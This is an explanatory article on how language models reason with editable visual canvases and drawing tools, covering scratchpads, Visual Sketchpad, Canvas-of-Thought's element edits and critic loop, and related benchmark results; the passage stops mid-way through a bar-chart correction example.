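# Editable Visual Canvases for Language-Model Reasoning: How They Work and When They Help or Mislead

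## Reasoning in text and reasoning on a canvas

Some language models solve problems using a canvas, which is a workspace outside the model's own text that holds a drawing or a structured page and persists from one step to the next. The model puts a triangle or a bar chart on the canvas, receives a picture of the result, changes part of it and continues. More commonly, models reason in words alone, writing out their steps without changing what they have already written.

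A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It produces them one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. The context window is everything the model can draw on for the next token, including its own output. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory and gives its size as up to one million tokens. Chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A multimodal model takes in both text and images, and the images also take up room in the context window.

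To run a program or move a line in a drawing, a language model has to make a tool call, a structured request that outside software carries out before returning a result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards. It receives nothing about what happens in between, so it sees only as much of its drawing as the software sends back.

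### A record that only grows

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced text scratchpads for language models in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to write down intermediate results before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text shows 9 + 7 giving a 6 and a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 plus the carry giving 8, and finally the answer, 86. The models trained on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved with size.

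Tracing did not always help. When Nye and colleagues had only 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that traced each Python program line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model that predicted the output directly. The model's context window was also limited to 1,024 tokens, a restriction that no longer applies. The researchers could test on only 212 of 500 tasks because the traces for the others did not fit into the model's output.

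A scratchpad of this sort is still append-only, so the model can add to it but can never change or shorten it. If the model writes a carry of 0 instead of 1 in the sum above, it gets 76. It may notice the mistake and write that the carry should have been 1, but the window then holds both carries, and at every later step the model has to use the second and ignore the first. Models often manage this, but it is a burden that someone with a pencil and an eraser doesn't have.

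Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, put the danger into a small equation. Let e_t be the gap between the solution as the model has it at step t and the correct one. Then, roughly,

e_{t+1} = J_t e_t + ε_t

where ε_t is the new error made at this step and J_t is the factor by which the step shrinks or magnifies the error it inherits. If the steps shrink errors, an early slip fades. If they magnify them, the slip can grow even though each step looks sensible given the one before. Cai and colleagues offer this as a way of thinking and not as a measurement, since a half-finished argument is not in general a vector that one can differentiate. They also caution that the known failures of models to correct themselves concern particular models, prompts and tasks.

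The model can only append text, but the software around it can also remove or replace earlier text. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes two ways to shorten long conversations. One clears the oldest tool results once the conversation passes a threshold (100,000 tokens by default) and leaves a placeholder for each. The other replaces the whole history with a summary that the model writes. Both are meant to save space and keep the model focused on relevant material. Clearing removes results by age, so it does not target a wrong carry, and a summary may drop the mistake or repeat it. A developer also can't correct the digit in a stored block of the model's reasoning, because Anthropic's software returns an error if the block is altered before it is sent back.

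### Why draw at all?

An editable record could consist of plain notes. The argument for making it a picture is much older than language models, and its best-known statement is Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), which compares two ways of storing the same facts. A "sentential" representation puts the facts in a single list, while a "diagrammatic" one gives each fact a location in a plane. The two are informationally equivalent if everything in one can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A list and a diagram can easily be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

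In Larkin and Simon's pulley problem, two weights hang from ropes that run over three pulleys, and the solver must find how heavy the second weight has to be to balance the first. The list and the diagram both lead through the same seven inferences to the same answer, a ratio of five to one. But a solver working from the list has to search for the facts used in each inference. Larkin and Simon counted 138 looks at list entries using a simple scanning rule. In the diagram, the next rope or pulley is always adjacent to the current one, so the solver has to do almost no searching.

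A diagram can also show facts that nobody has stated. For example, a drawing of a rectangle and its two diagonals shows the point where the diagonals cross.

Larkin and Simon limited this claim, hence the "sometimes" in their title. A diagram helps only a solver who knows how to read it, and it may not group the right facts together. They also assumed that people can read a diagram with almost no effort, an assumption that does not carry over to a multimodal model. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* that a model has to process a single image as thousands of small patches, which takes a lot of computation, and it may misread what it drew. If the rectangle is wrong, the crossing point will be wrong too, and it will look just as convincing. The 1987 argument gives a reason to try drawing with a model, but experiments are needed to find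 out whether it helps.

### A page of named elements

Chain of thought mixes up two things that a canvas keeps apart, namely the current state of the solution and the history of how the model got there. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Canvas-of-Thought*, state the difference formally. If S_t is the state at step t and a_t is the model's action, the next state is

S_{t+1} = δ(S_t, a_t)

In chain of thought, the function δ only appends new text to the old. On the canvas, δ can also overwrite or remove existing content. For example, a wrong carry of 0 in a box can be replaced with a 1, so the 0 is no longer on the page.

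They build the canvas out of ordinary web technology. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format that describes a picture as a set of shapes with coordinates, instead of as a grid of coloured dots. The DOM (Document Object Model) is the form in which a browser holds a web page in memory: a tree of elements, each of which may contain others. An element, on a canvas, is one separately named item such as a line, a label or a box. Here is a drawing with three:

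```
<svg id="fig" width="200" height="120">
  <rect id="r1" x="20" y="40" width="80" height="50" fill="blue"/>
  <text id="lbl" x="20" y="30">Box A</text>
</svg>
```

The element `fig` is the whole drawing. It has two children, a blue rectangle, `r1`, and a label, `lbl`, just above it. x and y give positions measured from the top left corner. To move the rectangle to the right, a model makes a tool call that names `r1` and sets its x to 110. The rest of the drawing does not change, and the model does not have to write it out again.

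This last property also has a drawback. The request did not include the label, so "Box A" stays at x = 20, above what is now empty space. The label has become a stale element, meaning one that was correct when the model drew it but no longer matches the rest of the canvas. A browser will display the result without an error because the page is still valid SVG.

### Source, render and action record

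"The drawing" can refer to the source, the render, or the action record. The source is the code or the page elements, such as the four lines above. The render is the image that software makes from the source. The action record is the list of tool calls the model has made so far. After the move, the source has the rectangle at x = 110 and no longer contains its old position. The render shows a blue box on the right, with no numbers or names. The action record contains the call that put the rectangle at x = 20, followed by the call that moved it.

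Systems differ in which of these the model can see at its next step. In the design of Sun and colleagues, the next prompt contains the task with its original image, the render, the action record, and comments from a critic, a model call that compares the render with the problem and reports mismatches. The software discards the written thought that led to the last action. The prompt also omits the current source, though for tasks that ask the model to improve an SVG copy of an image, it includes the starting SVG code. Otherwise the model must piece the source together from its earlier calls, which contain the fragments it inserted.

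The canvas is editable, but the action record beside it is still append-only. Sun and colleagues describe the canvas as holding the model's current best belief "rather than a history of trial-and-error". That is true of the canvas but not of the prompt, which still contains the rectangle's old position in an old tool call. The design discards the old reasoning, which makes the model more likely to rely on the current render, as intended, but doesn't guarantee it.

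In general-purpose tool use, each new request to one of Anthropic's models normally includes the earlier tool calls and their results, so old renders would accumulate alongside the current one. If the software clears old results, the calls remain by default, leaving the model with the commands but not the pictures they produced.

### Three ways to put a picture into the reasoning

An intermediate picture is any image that the model or its tools make or alter during reasoning and that the model sees before it answers. Some come from sources other than a canvas like the one above. Su and colleagues say the common idea is that the next step in the reasoning may be either text or a visual item, whereas older systems encoded the given image once and used only text after that.

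The simplest way to use a canvas is to crop or mark the image that came with the question. For example, a model can enlarge one corner or put a numbered box around each object. It can specify the region to the pixel, but a crop only selects part of the image and doesn't change it. Cropping can also go wrong in a way that is hard to notice afterwards. Su and colleagues give the example of a model that has to identify what a product is made of, but zooms in on the wooden table underneath and gives a fluent analysis of wood grain and varnish. Cropping does not require a special tool. Of the six models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), five call a ready-made crop-and-zoom function, while the sixth, Thyme, writes Python code to do the same thing.

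The second way, drawing with code or page elements, is the one that allows exact edits. To check whether a new sofa will fit into a room, a model can write a short program that draws the floor plan, then change one coordinate and run it again. Everything that does not depend on that coordinate stays the same. With page elements, the model can change one element by name and leave the others alone. Some programs hardly need the picture. In the tasks that *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) sets, the software that runs the program keeps every intermediate result as data, the program computes the answer from the pixel values, and the model only copies out that answer.

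The third way is for the model to make a new picture with its own image generator, for example a lifelike view of the same room with the sofa in place. This can capture things that are tedious to put into words or coordinates. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, argues that many spatial relations cannot be described in text of any reasonable length. But the picture has no separate "sofa" element to edit. If the model instructs the generator to move the sofa further left, the generator produces a whole new picture, in which the lamp may also have moved. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) presents REIMAGIN, a system that accepts this drawback in order to use a single generator that takes instructions in plain language, so nobody has to build a new tool for each kind of change. Other systems keep the picture as numbers inside the model and never turn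 it into pixels, so people cannot inspect it.

Surveys draw these boundaries in different places. Su and colleagues sort systems by whether a fixed tool, a program the model writes, or the model itself does the visual work, so an auxiliary line that a ready-made tool adds to a geometry figure is in the same class as a crop. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind with Eyes*, sort by whether the picture changes, which puts the line and the crop in different classes. Neither distinction is much help in judging how easily the model can edit the line, because that depends on how the line is stored. The model can move the line with one tool call if it is still a named SVG element, but if the tool has merged it into the figure's pixels, the model can remove it only by going back to an earlier copy.

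## Drawing by writing code: Visual Sketchpad and the commercial systems after it

Visual Sketchpad, a system from June 2024, stores its geometry figures as Python code, so the model adds a line to a figure by adding code to the program. In *Visual SKETCHPAD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo drawing tools and a prompt explaining how to use them, without training the models further. The models and their scores are long out of date, but the commercial systems that followed use nearly the same loop.

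### Thought, action, observation

Each round of the loop has three parts. The model writes a thought p_t, which is a plan for the next step, and then an action a_t, which is a block of Python code. Outside software runs the code and returns an observation o_{t+1}, usually a new picture. The context then becomes

c_{t+1} = (c_t, p_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Since c_t contains all the earlier rounds, the context after three rounds holds the question, three plans, three programs and three results. The formula has no term that removes anything. The model ends the loop by writing an answer and the word "terminate" when it judges that it has enough information.

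One example asks for angle EIC, which has its corner at I, in a figure that also contains a line BD. In its first thought, the model plans to draw a line IX from I, parallel to BD. Its action edits the figure's code, and the observation is the same figure with IX added. A straight line that crosses two parallel lines makes the same angle with both, so the model can use angles at BD to find angles at I. Suppose, for illustration, that the line through E and I crosses BD at 40° and the line through C and I crosses it at 25°. If IX runs between the arms of angle EIC and makes these angles with them, then angle EIC is 40° + 25° = 65°.

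For geometry, Hu and colleagues gave the model the picture of the figure together with the source code that draws it. This removes much of the difficulty of redrawing. Here is a simplified version with invented coordinates, using the Python plotting library Matplotlib:

```
plt.plot([0, 6], [0, 2])         # BD, in the code the model received
plt.plot([1, 4], [3, 4], "--")   # IX, added by the model
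```

BD goes 6 units across and 2 up. Adding half of that step to the point I at (1, 3) gives X at (4, 4), so IX is exactly parallel to BD. The model can work this out without looking at the picture. With only a photo of a textbook page, it would first have to estimate where B, D and I are, and poor estimates would put the line in the wrong place. The geometry scores are therefore little evidence of how well the model can draw on a figure that it can only see.

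Photographs have no source code, and the prompt for them includes a warning that the model is "not good at locating things" by coordinates. The model's programs call specialist vision models instead. One draws labelled boxes around objects, another covers each object with a numbered coloured mask, and a third colours the image by distance from the camera. Another tool searches for small objects by sliding a window over the image in 16 overlapping positions.

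The model needs to see each result before it plans the next step, as a log in the paper shows. GPT-4o is asked whether a red balloon is above or below a white one. It first requests boxes around both balloons, but the picture comes back without any. It then switches to the sliding window, receives several enlarged patches, sees both balloons in two of them and answers that the red one is below. Visprog, an older system, writes its whole program in advance, so it can't change its plan this way. When Hu and colleagues ran Visprog with GPT-4o, it scored 32.4% on V\*, a test about small details in images, compared with 66.0% for GPT-4o alone and 80.3% for GPT-4o with Sketchpad.

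### What the drawings added in 2024

The mathematical tests covered geometry, networks, functions and chess. In the maximum-flow task, the model receives a table of capacities and must find how much can pass through a network from one point to another. Isomorphism asks whether two networks have the same structure, and connectivity whether a path joins two points. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

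| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with Sketchpad | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 37.5 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Maximum flow | 32.8 | 96.8 | 25.0 | 66.3 |
| Isomorphism | 62.5 | 97.6 | 50.8 | 65.3 |
| Connectivity | 66.0 | 97.6 | 96.1 | 98.4 |
| Convex or concave function | 57.0 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
| Even or odd function | 80.5 | 71.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| Winner of a chess game | 50.4 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 64.6 |

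The paper gives two average gains for GPT-4o, 12.7% in the abstract and 11.2% in the main text, but the seven differences in its table average 12.0 percentage points. For GPT-4 Turbo, they average 23.4 points, as the paper states. The discrepancy for GPT-4o is small and matters less than how uneven the gains are. Maximum flow alone accounts for almost half of GPT-4o's total gain, and without it the average drops to 7.1 points.

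The geometry gain may come from very few problems. Hu and colleagues list the sizes of their other test sets but not the geometry set. All four geometry scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 24 (9, 11, 15 and 16) or out of 48. If the set had 24 or 48 problems, GPT-4o's improvement from 62.5% to 66.7% amounts to one or two more correct answers.

Hu and colleagues write that Sketchpad improves both models on every task and that GPT-4 Turbo reaches over 90% on the two function tasks, but their table shows otherwise. GPT-4 Turbo reached 77.3% on one function task, and on the other, identifying even or odd functions, it lost 9 points when it could draw. They don't explain the loss. A function is even if f(−x) = f(x), so its graph is symmetric about the y-axis. A plot can make a function look even when it isn't, as x² + 0.01x does on most scales. Yet GPT-4o gained 10.3 points on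 the same task, so the plots can't be the whole explanation. For some other functions, a plot is a shortcut to the answer. One prompt asks whether 7.57 − 0.08|x| is convex or concave, and its graph is an upside-down V, which means it is concave.

Hu and colleagues concede in a footnote that algebra is the correct way for people to do these function tasks. They had the models plot the functions instead because language models made mistakes in the algebra. That reason mostly no longer applies. OpenAI's launch page for its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

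It is also unclear how much of the gain on networks comes from pictures. The models drew the networks with networkx, a Python library that can also compute a maximum flow or test for isomorphism directly. The prompts suggest using it only for drawing, but the paper doesn't test models that can run code but get no picture back. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 97% on all three network tasks, which looks more like the result of running an algorithm than of reading a drawing. GPT-4o, which Hu and colleagues consider better at understanding images, improved less on all three.

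One experiment in Visual Sketchpad does isolate the effect of the picture. It showed GPT-4o's last drawing for each problem to two open models, LLaVA-NeXT 13B and 34B, which drew nothing themselves. On maximum flow, the 34B model rose from 0.8% to 14.1% and the 13B model from 7.8% to 10.2%. On chess, the 13B model rose from 5.8% to 36.7%, while the 34B model barely changed. So the pictures carry some usable information, but these models got far less out of the flow drawings than GPT-4o got out of drawing and code together. The comparison is rough because they were also much weaker models. A picture wasn't necessary for chess, since Claude 3 Opus picked the right outcome in 74.4% of games from text alone, more than either OpenAI model managed with a drawn board.

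On photographs, GPT-4o gained an average of 8.6 points over seven tasks, and here the table and the abstract agree. Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, Set-of-Mark, which puts numbered masks on everything in the image before the model starts. With only the marked image, GPT-4o did better on spatial relations (83.2%, against 72.0% without marks and 81.1% with Sketchpad) and worse on the other three tasks. On V\* it fell from 66.0% to 49.0%. Showing it the unmarked original as well raised this to 68.1%, so marks can evidently cover up what the model needs to see.

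### Built-in image tools at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini moved part of this loop into the model's training. *Thinking with images* (OpenAI, April 2025) describes models that crop, zoom and rotate a user's image during their chain of thought, without separate specialist models. On V\* they reached 95.7%, about 15 points above GPT-4o with Sketchpad a year earlier. The underlying models differ too much to attribute the whole gain to the tools. The higher score also doesn't establish that the answers depended on the returned crops, which would have to be tested separately. Most of what OpenAI describes is inspection of a given image, whereas Sketchpad could also draw a figure from a formula alone.

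OpenAI listed three limitations. The models may make redundant tool calls, which make the reasoning far too long. They still make basic perception mistakes, and a misread image can lead to a wrong answer even when the tool calls were right. They may also try different approaches on different attempts at the same problem, and some of those approaches fail. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT and deprecated them for developers.

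Google followed in January 2026. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a "Think, Act, Observe" loop in which the model plans, writes and runs Python code that changes or analyses the image, and then receives the changed image, which the software appends to the context window. This is the same loop that Hu and colleagues used, with different names for the steps.

In Google's main example of drawing, a user asks how many fingers are on a hand. The model writes code that puts a numbered box on each finger, looks at the result and gives the count. Doshi calls this a "visual scratchpad" and writes that it makes the answer rest on "pixel-perfect understanding". That is too strong, because the boxes are only as accurate as the model's first look at the hand. The tutorial *Gemini Code Execution* (2025) shows the code that a Gemini model wrote for a similar request,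 counting wrenches on a pegboard. The program draws four boxes labelled "wrench" at coordinates the model typed in, and does not search the image itself, so the model had settled on four before it drew anything. If it had missed a fifth wrench, the program would still have run without error and drawn four boxes. The drawing does give the model a second chance to notice a missed object, since an object without a box is conspicuous, but the model may still overlook it.

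According to Doshi, code execution gives Gemini 3 Flash a "consistent 5-10% quality boost" on most vision benchmarks. This is the company's own figure, and it could mean either percentage points or a relative gain. It also covers cropping, calculation and drawing together, so the share due to drawing is unknown. At launch the model zoomed in on small details without being asked, but other steps, such as rotating an image or doing calculations from it, needed an explicit request in the prompt.

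According to Google's developer documentation page *Code execution*, a program may run for at most 30 seconds, and if it produces an error, the model can rewrite it up to five times. But an error message appears only when the code fails to run, so the model won't get one for code that runs but draws a box around the wrong object.

### Drawing tools in the models of late 2026

When the makers of current models write about drawing, they mostly mean drawings for the user. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra mentions generating plots from scientific data, and building a website and testing it. Google's *Agentic vision*, the documentation for its robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 2, has the model draw coloured arrows from pieces of rubbish to the right bins and return the picture as its answer.

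A robotics example from Google comes closer to drawing as a way of thinking. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Gemini 4 Argon taught a four-legged robot to open a pedal bin and throw away cans. The model first wrote code for a simulated bin with moving parts, in the physics simulator MuJoCo, for the robot to practise with. It can build such simulations from camera images or sketches on paper. Unlike a picture, a simulation lets the model try something and find out what happens.

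In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) reports that text models released in the second half of 2026 draw much better than earlier ones, and that their drawings are easy to change because they consist of code. Willison asked Gemini 4 Neon for an SVG poster about the kakapo, a flightless parrot. Google's AI Studio, where the model was running, doesn't render SVG, so the model couldn't see the poster. Some text didn't fit inside its rounded box, and Willison had to send back pictures of the mistakes before the model could fix them. In the terms of the loop, the model produced thoughts and actions, but Willison supplied the observations.

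The best recent evidence on how models use such tools while reasoning comes from outside the companies. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for running code and viewing images. Each model tries every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

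For one question, Artificial Analysis published in detail the steps several models took. The image shows a gel in which proteins have separated by molecular weight, with a vertical scale in kilodaltons (kDa). The task is to find spot 22 and estimate the range its weight falls in. The correct answer is 40–50 kDa.

GPT-6 Astra made one copy of the image at four times the size, looked at it and answered correctly after six turns, without drawing anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also answered correctly, but took 18 turns. It measured the marks on the scale, drew reference lines across the gel and calculated a weight for each of several points: about 53 kDa for the printed number "22", 49.7 for the tip of the arrow that leads from the number to the spot, and 48.7 for the faint spot itself.

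Grok 4.7 answered 50–70 kDa after 27 turns, in which it looked at 20 images with grids, reference lines and labelled pixels. In its last annotated picture, it circled the printed "22" in orange and the tip of the arrow in red. The tip lay on the green line Grok had drawn for 50 kDa. Its answer cited the number and the arrow, and Artificial Analysis concludes that the model probably took its range from these annotations and not from the spot. Sonnet's calculation shows the size of the mistake, since the number lies above the 50 kDa line and the spot below it. Grok's lines were apparently good enough to measure with, but it measured the wrong thing and didn't correct this in 20 looks at the image.

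This is a single question, and others may have gone differently. But the overall results also suggest that more drawing and checking does not guarantee better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 59%, although Sonnet makes 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Artificial Analysis also finds that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. The inconsistency that OpenAI described in 2025 persists, more in some models than in others. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solve about three-quarters of the questions at least once in three attempts, but Kimi gets only 45% right all three times.

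Tests of office work now also include marking up images. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) reports on 200 tasks designed by Google DeepMind, in which models work from architectural drawings, circuit diagrams or medical scans and produce reports, slides or annotated images. Claude Fable 5.2 leads overall, meeting 57% of the harder criteria by weight, while two of Google's own models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, lead on tasks that produce an image. The scores rate the finished file, so they don't show whether drawing helped a model think.

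### Every change is another picture

All of these systems share a weakness implied by the formula for the context. Suppose the model draws IX in the wrong direction, notices the mistake and redraws it. The context now contains a figure with the wrong line and a figure with the right one, along with both programs. The model can identify the current figure only from their order and from whatever it has written about them. A wrong carry in a written sum causes the same problem, but here the outdated item is a whole picture in which every line but one is still correct.

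The old pictures also add to the bill and the computing time. On GPT-4o, Sketchpad used about 2,200 tokens for a question about a convex function and about 26,600 for a V\* question, where the model may look at many patches. In *Huge escalation in input tokens when using code_interpreter*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer describes sending about 12 images to o3. The request used 8,953 input tokens without the code tool and 129,487 with it, more than 14 times as many. According to a reply, each image the model generates goes back in as input for further reasoning. The number of input tokens can grow faster than the number of pictures. If the software sends the whole context again at each step, a run that adds 20 pictures one at a time makes the model process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 pictures in total, though providers usually charge less for the repeated part.

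Small corrections are clumsy too. Sketchpad's detection tool keeps the original photograph next to the annotated copy, and to remove one wrong box the model has to go back to the original and redraw the others. In a figure made by code, the model can delete the command that draws IX, but it has to rerun the program to see the effect. Canvas-of-Thought instead lets the model change a single element by name. A program that stays in memory can do something similar, since Matplotlib can remove one line from an existing figure. But the model still receives the result as another complete picture, and the earlier one, with the wrong line in it, stays in the context.

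## Canvas-of-Thought: inserting, replacing and removing elements

Sun and colleagues published Canvas-of-Thought in February 2026. They ran the method on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, without further training. They gave the models instructions and tools for editing a web page, which they call a notebook.

### A tree of named elements

Formally, the canvas at any moment is a state

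S = {V, E, P}

V is the set of elements, which can stand for points in a geometry figure, components in a circuit or steps in an argument. E holds the relations between them, mainly which element contains which, but also other links, such as those defined in the page's styling rules. P holds each element's attributes, such as coordinates and colour. In the earlier drawing of a blue rectangle labelled "Box A", V contains `fig`, `r1` and `lbl`. E records that `fig` contains `r1` and `lbl`, and P includes x = 20 for both.

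The page normally starts empty. If the task is to improve an SVG copy of an image, the page starts with a first draft under the identifier `main_svg`.

Every edit refers to an element by its identifier. The software keeps a hash table, a data structure that maps each identifier directly to its element in memory, so finding `r1` takes about as long after two hundred edits as after two.

Tools that edit ordinary text or code often have no identifiers to use, so they find the place to change by matching a piece of the existing text. This can go wrong if the same text occurs twice. The patching procedure in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a study of edit formats for code, fails when this happens. One format tested in *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) changes the first match, which may be the wrong one. A drawing of a house with five identical windows would often cause this problem. A unique identifier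 avoids it. Sun and colleagues instruct the model to make identifiers unique, but the checks they describe don't cover duplicates. If the model calls two bars `bar1`, the table can point to only one of them.

The model also has to pick the right identifier. In *MM-SVGEdit*, Yang, Gao and Liu (2026) gave models the SVG code of an app screen and an editing instruction, and asked for the identifiers of the elements to change. GPT-4o got 88.1% right when the instruction concerned one element, but only 60.0% when it concerned several. A much smaller model they trained for the task got 94.2% and 93.4%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. Function calls worked better for making the edit than changing the SVG code directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 97.2% of edits correctly with function calls and 89.7% without. On a canvas, the model has usually chosen the identifiers itself,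 which should help, but the rendered image doesn't show them.

Before a new fragment enters the page, a parser turns its text into elements and rejects the fragment if a tag is malformed or an attribute is missing. Sun and colleagues write that this keeps the canvas "in a globally consistent state", but the parser can guarantee that only for the syntax. For example, a bar that starts at x = 280 and is 87 pixels wide is valid SVG even if it extends past the edge of a drawing 300 pixels wide.

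### Four edits and their side effects

The next state is S_{t+1} = δ(S_t, a_t), where the action a_t is one of four edits:

| Edit | Tool | What the model supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | `insert_element` | a parent, a new fragment and, optionally, the sibling it should precede | the fragment becomes a child of the parent |
| Modify | `modify_element` | a target and new attribute values | the new values overwrite the old ones |
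| Replace | `replace_element` | a target and a new fragment | the fragment takes the target's place in the tree |
| Delete | `remove_element` | a target | the target disappears with all its descendants |

SVG paints elements in the order they appear, so an inserted element can cover others. A white box inserted last will hide whatever is underneath. Leaving out the parent is worse, because the new element then lands outside the drawing, which Sun and colleagues warn is "usually WRONG". Browsers don't normally draw a rectangle that is outside any SVG, so the edit succeeds but nothing appears.

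Modifying an element changes only the attributes listed in the call, but the element's children can inherit some of them. For example, setting the fill of `fig` to red turns the label red, because the label has no colour of its own, but leaves the rectangle blue. A label's text is not an attribute, so changing "Box A" to "Box B" requires replacing the label.

The model can also use attributes as memory. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, it must find which faces of an unfolded cube will be opposite each other when the cube is folded. When it finds a pair, such as faces 1 and 4, it colours them blue. Their instructions reserve blue for what the model is currently working on, green for verified results and red for contradictions. The model assigns these colours based on its own conclusions, so it can also colour a wrong result green.

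The new element takes the old one's position under the same parent. In a browser, replacing an element also removes everything inside it, so the new fragment has to include any children that should stay. It should also repeat the old identifier. If the model replaces `lbl` with an element called `label2`, later edits to `lbl` have no target.

Deleting an element also deletes its descendants in the tree, but nothing else. Removing `fig` removes the rectangle and its label, while removing only the rectangle, `r1`, leaves the label behind. Sun and colleagues say that deletion clears away invalid lines of reasoning, but this works only if the model has put the conclusions inside the element they depend on. The set E can contain other kinds of links, but the deletion formula doesn't use them.

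*PhysScope* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for physics problems that tracks these dependencies explicitly. Each fact, equation or diagram in its memory comes with a list of the items it directly relies on. If the model corrects the value of a mass, the software also invalidates the energy equation that used the old value and every diagram based on it. The software doesn't work out the new results, and it can't follow a dependency that the model didn't declare. Switching off invalidation lowered the score on a set of 512 problems from 41.2% to 35.7%. Nesting elements on a canvas could reproduce only part of this tracking, because an element has one parent and a conclusion usually depends on several facts.

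Sun and colleagues' instructions include a fifth tool, `clear`, which empties the page but is missing from their formal list of actions. They recommend it when the first draft of a drawing is completely wrong and repairing it would take too many calls. Clearing also removes `main_svg`, so the model has to insert a new drawing before it can edit elements inside it.

### One round of the loop

The inference algorithm repeats these steps:

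1. The software renders the current page.
2. The model receives the task, the original image, the render and the record of earlier rounds.
3. The model writes a short thought and a tool call. If it gives a final answer instead, the loop ends.
4. The software carries out the edit and renders the page again.
5. The critic compares the new render with the original image and writes a report.
6. The software adds the edit and the report to the record and discards the thought.

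The second render is the same picture that the next round starts with, so one render per round would be enough in practice. Sun and colleagues allowed up to six rounds in their experiments.

Canvas-of-Thought is meant to keep each thought small. The model should analyse one thing, put the result on the canvas and only then go on to the next, instead of solving the problem in one long passage and drawing it afterwards. The algorithm makes one edit per round, but in some of the published examples the model makes two tool calls in a row.

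Sun and colleagues also write out what the model receives for its next step:

C_{t+1} = {I, ActionHistory_{0…t}, V_state, h_{t+1}}

I is the task, ActionHistory is the list of all edits so far, V_state is the latest render, and h_{t+1} is the critic's latest report. The algorithm differs slightly, as it also passes on the original image and keeps all earlier reports.

Canvas-of-Thought calls the process "Markovian-like". A process is Markov, or memoryless, if what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how it came about. The canvas is memoryless because the current page and the edit together determine the next page. But the model's choice of edit also depends on the action history, which still contains old values. Two runs that reach the same page through different edits may therefore continue differently.

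The software can't solve this just by dropping the action history, because the model often needs its earlier calls to know what to name in its next edit. Replacing the history with the page's current source code would make the process much closer to memoryless, but the prompt would then grow with the size of the drawing.

Discarding the thoughts keeps the prompt shorter and prevents the model from rereading a faulty argument. Sun and colleagues justify this by saying that the essence of each thought is already on the canvas, but that is true only if the model put it there. If the model considers drawing a line through B, rejects the idea and draws one through C, the canvas shows only the line through C, so the model may try B again a few rounds later. The critic's old reports may help by showing why the model changed something, so it matters whether the software keeps all of them or only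 the latest.

### The critic

In the main design, the critic is a separate model call that sorts mismatches between the render and the original image into three categories: attribute errors (wrong properties, such as a wrong colour), false existences (elements with no counterpart in the original) and spatial conflicts (elements in the wrong place). According to one of the formulas, the critic's input also includes the text of the task, which is necessary when a problem has no picture, as in Sun and colleagues' example of a geometry question about angle bisectors.

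Canvas-of-Thought describes the critic as a "hard constraint validator" and its report as a "visual gradient". Both terms are overstated. The software calculates no gradient, and the model receives the report as ordinary text, which it may misunderstand or ignore. The algorithm also accepts the model's answer and ends the loop even if the critic has reported a problem. The parser does enforce a hard constraint, because it keeps malformed fragments off the page.

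For copying images as SVG, Sun and colleagues simplified the critic. The software returns the render with a request to compare it with the original, covering missing elements, colours, shapes, sizes and positions. The solving model makes this comparison at the start of its next thought. This saves a call, but the model now has to find its own mistakes. If the software discards these thoughts like any others, the findings are lost unless the model acts on them immediately or writes them on the canvas.

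When Liu and colleagues ran Canvas-of-Thought for comparison with their own system, they used a separate critic to check the drawing and the formulas on the notebook, and to look for errors in physics, mathematics and logic. They allowed up to six rounds of editing, six critiques and four attempts at putting the answer in the required format, so a task could take 16 calls. The average was 2.39 calls. Acting on a critique takes at least three calls, one to make the edit, one for the critique and one to respond. At least a fifth of the tasks must therefore have ended before the solving model could respond to any criticism. About three-quarters of the tasks were short questions about reading a diagram, which may not have needed much drawing.

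### Correcting a bar chart

Sun and colleagues demonstrate the whole process on a three-bar chart of fuelling costs. The model receives the original image, a faulty SVG copy and a rendering of that copy. It has to correct the copy so that someone could use it to work out the average fuelling cost excluding the Ford F150. The costs and labels must be legible and next to the right bars.

In the first round, the model compares the two pictures and finds several problems. The third bar starts at x = 280 and is 87 pixels wide, so it runs to 367, past the edge of the 300-pixel-wide drawing. The bars are the wrong shade of purple and have square corners where the original has slightly rounded ones. The costs and labels are out of place because the bars are. The model then inserts a block of notes called `analysis` outside the drawing, listing five issues, even though Sun and colleagues instruct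 it not to write its reasoning on the canvas in this kind of task.

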